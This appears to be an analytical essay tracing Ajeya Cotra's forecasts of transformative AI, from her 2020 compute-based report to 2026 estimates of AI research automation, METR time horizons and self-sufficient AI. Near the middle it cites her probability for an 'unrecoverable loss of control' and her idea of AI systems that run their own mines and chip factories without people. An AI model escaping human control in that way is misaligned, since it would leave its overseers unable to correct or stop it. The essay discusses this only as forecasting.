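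The robots matter more to her argument than she suggested, because transformative AI must be able to speed up the whole economy. Suppose the lightly regulated digital part is a tenth of the economy and the rest keeps growing by 2% a year. For the total to grow by 20%, the digital part would have to grow by 182%, nearly tripling in a year. The required growth would be lower if the digital share of the economy rose, but things that become abundant usually become cheap, which holds their share down.

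Her definition answers part of Docker's objection. She asks what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so a regulator who forbids a profitable use delays the growth but not the date she is forecasting. Her definition doesn't answer the point about slow experiments, because they would hold back growth even in a free market.

So far, progress has been about as uneven as she expected. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, a field that needs no laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. All three authors work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but they caution that speeding up some tasks may do little for science if other essential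 tasks remain bottlenecks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower transformation than Cotra. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He accepts that the comparison could fail if AI began to improve itself and caused a sharp break. Cotra's median forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, so they disagree largely about how sharp that break would be and how quickly it would reach the rest of the economy.

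### Running out of data

Cotra named a shortage of training data as one of the few things that could make her forecast badly wrong, and said she hadn't thought about it as much as she would like. Under the formula in her 2020 report, a brain-sized model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points (1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8). If the model gets feedback every second, that is about 20 million years of experience, nearly 7,000 times the 3,000 years of reading on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

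She suggested paying people to produce data. A developer who spends $1 million on a training run will collect whatever text is free, but one who spends $1 billion can also pay scientists and engineers to write material that teaches the model efficiently. At $50 an hour, though, a further $1 billion buys only 20 million hours of their work, about one ten-thousandth of what a brain-sized model needs.

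Models would have to produce most of the remaining training data. Cotra thought smaller models could write data for larger ones, and that reinforcement learning would let a model generate its own, because it learns from which of its answers was better. The supply is practically infinite for chess and theorem proving. She was confident that this would be enough only if the transformative model was "not too enormous".

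Lack of data hasn't stopped progress since then. Reinforcement learning is one of Todd's four working drivers, and the best score on FrontierMath, where a program can check the answers, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026. But Cotra had given mathematics as an example of a field with endless data. In some other work, only an experienced person can tell a good answer from a bad one, and doing so may take months. Those judgements are scarce however many answers there are, so success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that a lack of data won't stop progress there.

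### Abilities that AI might not learn

Docker's final doubt was whether people have some special ability, perhaps creativity, that machine learning can't reproduce. He admitted that people who asked this in the past had ended up embarrassed. As an example, he asked whether a model could find a new theory in physics just by reading what already exists.

Cotra shared some of his scepticism about learning from reading alone. She expected developers to train a physics model by having it propose experiments and write papers, and giving it feedback on each. The tasks would start short and easy and get harder. Feedback on a truly new theory may be hard to provide, because the people grading the proposals may not recognise a good one and experiments to test it may take years.

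She also thought that great insights matter less to growth than the many little-known small improvements. Einstein's work ended up being used in GPS, but she believed the small improvements had added far more economic value in total. She offered no measurement of this, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one, since many small improvements depend on an earlier large insight.

The results in mathematics have weakened Docker's objection more than Cotra's argument did. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. Unlike a proof, however, a theory in physics has to match the world as well as be correct on paper. In the scientists' messages that Liao and colleagues studied, AI often proposed directions to explore, but for specific research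 questions, the scientist typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

Cotra expected the first transformative systems to be better than people at some things and worse at others. She guessed that their main weakness would be learning something totally new quickly, and that wide knowledge would make up for it, as with the coding models she discussed. AI that surpassed people at everything might come later and work quite differently.

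The guess means her forecast depends less on AI matching people in every respect, but it is in tension with her reliance on automated AI research. Researchers at the frontier regularly meet results nobody has seen before. Cotra believed that most of their progress comes from small variations on known methods, and if so, a system with a vast memory can do much of the work. But if progress depends on making sense of surprises, slow learning would hold AI back at the task she expected it to automate first.

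## Her forecasts since 2022 and what the 2020 model got wrong

Most of Cotra's forecasts since the interview concern events other than transformative AI, so their dates are not directly comparable with 2040. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she warned that once a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, defining it differently can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives.

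### From remote jobs to self-sufficient AI

In November 2023 Cotra discussed timelines on the forum LessWrong with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. They forecast when AI would be able to do more than 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Cotra's median was 13 years away, or about 2036, while Kokotajlo's was four years away and Erdil's was 40. Her median in 2022 had been 2040, but she then had in mind the automation of most AI research. Automating nearly all remote work is harder, so her timeline had shortened by more than four years.

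About a year later she wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially. She had funded new tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours, and had expected AI to master them during 2026. By the end of 2024, AI seemed likely to do so in early 2025, almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she still had no assistant that could book flights or shop for her, and she got almost no use out of AI agents.

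She gave no new date, but said her timelines were now similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. He put his own at the geometric mean of her 2023 estimate (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (four years), which works out to about seven years. She also said she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and people like him, so her agreement adds little independent evidence.

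In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 20 October 2025, she argued that the world might be approaching an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. She wanted better early warning systems and rules requiring AI companies to be more open. She later joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) proposed a much more demanding milestone: a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. These systems would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her there, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and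 put his median at 50 years.

On 14 January she published probabilities for the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She thought that firing them in January would basically have stopped progress. She gave 5% to AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every domain, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. She thought AI would most likely surpass the experts if research were automated by the middle of the year and very rapid progress followed. By her numbers, if AI research were automated in 2026, the chance of AI surpassing every expert by the end of the year would be at most 50%.

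### A software forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra's January predictions also covered METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the AI completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The record had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra predicted 24 hours instead because the recent pace might have been faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

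On 5 March she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and ten months of the year remained. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires the horizon to double about every 3.3 months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, so she was assuming the faster recent pace would continue.

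It may be impossible to score either forecast. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

Cotra also doubted that the measure means much for tasks longer than a few weeks, because people can split a month-long software project into shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might take on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

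A long time horizon on software tasks also doesn't translate directly into automated AI research. Redwood Research found that AI could complete work that would take a human months when it could easily check its own results, such as a program that must pass tests. The time horizon on such tasks was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. But much of the research at AI companies needs expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try, and Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly.

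### Six milestones

In April 2026 Cotra replaced the single idea of automation with three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make at least some progress without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up the work, as it would in chess. She applied each threshold to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI, from power plants to chip factories.

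Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. She expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn it had already come. She thought the equivalent of millions of AI researchers would take the field from parity to supremacy within another year.

Of these, research parity is closest to the lower threshold she used for her 2040 median. If the two are roughly equivalent, her forecast moved ten years earlier in less than four years. Production parity matters more for economic growth because it requires machines to do physical work too.

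### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI was speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

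Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The public evidence is also thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. They also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

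Cotra had not worked on the report or seen its redacted parts. She responded to it on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), calling it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

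She then argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, and their growth rates add. If better methods supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If better methods supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain.

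Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that their labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised the figure for tripling to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. She compared a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which helps far more than having ten times as many colleagues.

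The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour counts for two thirds of the research and compute for one third, the range of four to nine falls to about three to five. If the shares are reversed, it becomes 8 to 27. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the original formula gives a speed-up of about three before any allowance for harder ideas. The staff reports give some support to the figure of ten, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) caution in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such reports may be too optimistic.

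### "Superintelligence within a year"

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage from Cotra's November post. If one takes the near-doubling at face value and assumes that AI's contribution grows smoothly, she wrote, the naive implication is extreme superintelligence within a year. The pace had taken about a year to double. At the doubled pace, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks, so the total would never exceed 12 months. She added that software efficiency must have a ceiling, but expected it to be very far away.

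A single doubling can't show that the pace will follow this curve. If the pace instead rises by the same amount each year, it will be three times the old pace after another year. Cotra's own point that new ideas get harder to find is also a reason for caution, since AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the pace steady. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

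Other forecasters also moved their dates. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They think METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that a chance of under 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

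### The pace of better methods

By April 2026 Cotra's medians were about 20 years earlier than the 2050 median in her 2020 report. In his retrospective on the report, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that her assumptions about spending and chip prices were roughly right and that the large error was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

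Efficiency that grows 30% a year rises about fivefold over six years (1.3^6). At 200% a year, it triples annually and rises about 730-fold (3^6). The pace may have risen again since then. Cotra estimates that methods at Anthropic now improve two to three times as fast as they did before the acceleration. If they were improving threefold a year before it, her estimate implies 9-fold to 27-fold a year now.

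Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image recognition model halved every 16 months. In 2020 Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers could test their ideas directly on that narrow task but not yet on a transformative model. She also said she had thought less about algorithmic progress than about any other main part of the forecast. Her caution explains only a small part of the error, since halving every 16 months gives about a 23-fold reduction over six years, still far short of 730-fold.

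In the simplified calculation for 2035, improving methods threefold a year cuts the compute required by a factor of about 14 million instead of 64. A training run that year then achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, a level the original assumptions don't reach until the early 2050s. If nothing limits how far methods can improve, correcting this rate alone moves the report's median from about 2050 to the mid-2030s.

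Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 mostly for reasons other than the algorithmic error, above all the lower bar, but that error still did much to make the report's date late. Correcting it makes the date about 15 years earlier. Her hardware correction and the shorter horizon together reduce the cost of training about 300-fold, which makes the date roughly six years earlier at the report's pace of progress. The algorithmic error was the largest numerical error in the model, and she had not corrected it when she reached 2040.

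Her original worry is still partly justified. Researchers measure algorithmic progress on tasks models can already do, and methods that reduce the compute needed for those tasks may help less with abilities that no model has yet.

### The forecasts together

The table leaves out her forecasts of benchmark scores other than the METR time horizon, and of revenue and public opinion.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
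|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI, using the date when training becomes affordable | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 |
| October 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by "more like 2040" |
| November 2023 | AI can do over 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 |
| Around the end of 2024 | Same discussion | Substantially earlier, no date |
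| January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Plausible within 5 to 10 years; 2.5% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI better than the top expert in every domain | 5% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median of 24 hours |
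| March 2026 | METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| April 2026 | Adequacy in AI research | Within a couple of years |
| April 2026 | Parity in AI research | 50% by early 2030 |
| April 2026 | Parity in AI production | 50% by mid-2032 |
| November 2026 | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, if the doubling is real and acceleration is smooth |

Economic growth is still far below the 20 to 30% a year in her definition of transformative AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) used 2% as the current rate for the most advanced economies.

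Companies already sell AI widely, so a system able to produce tenfold growth should have had some visible effect by now, though low growth alone doesn't prove that transformative AI is absent. Cotra thinks the main disagreement is about what happens after AI can do scientists' intellectual work. Some people expect such AI only to keep growth at 2% for longer, or to add half a percentage point. They could accept her date of early 2030 for parity in AI research and still expect the economy to grow by no more than 2.5% a year.
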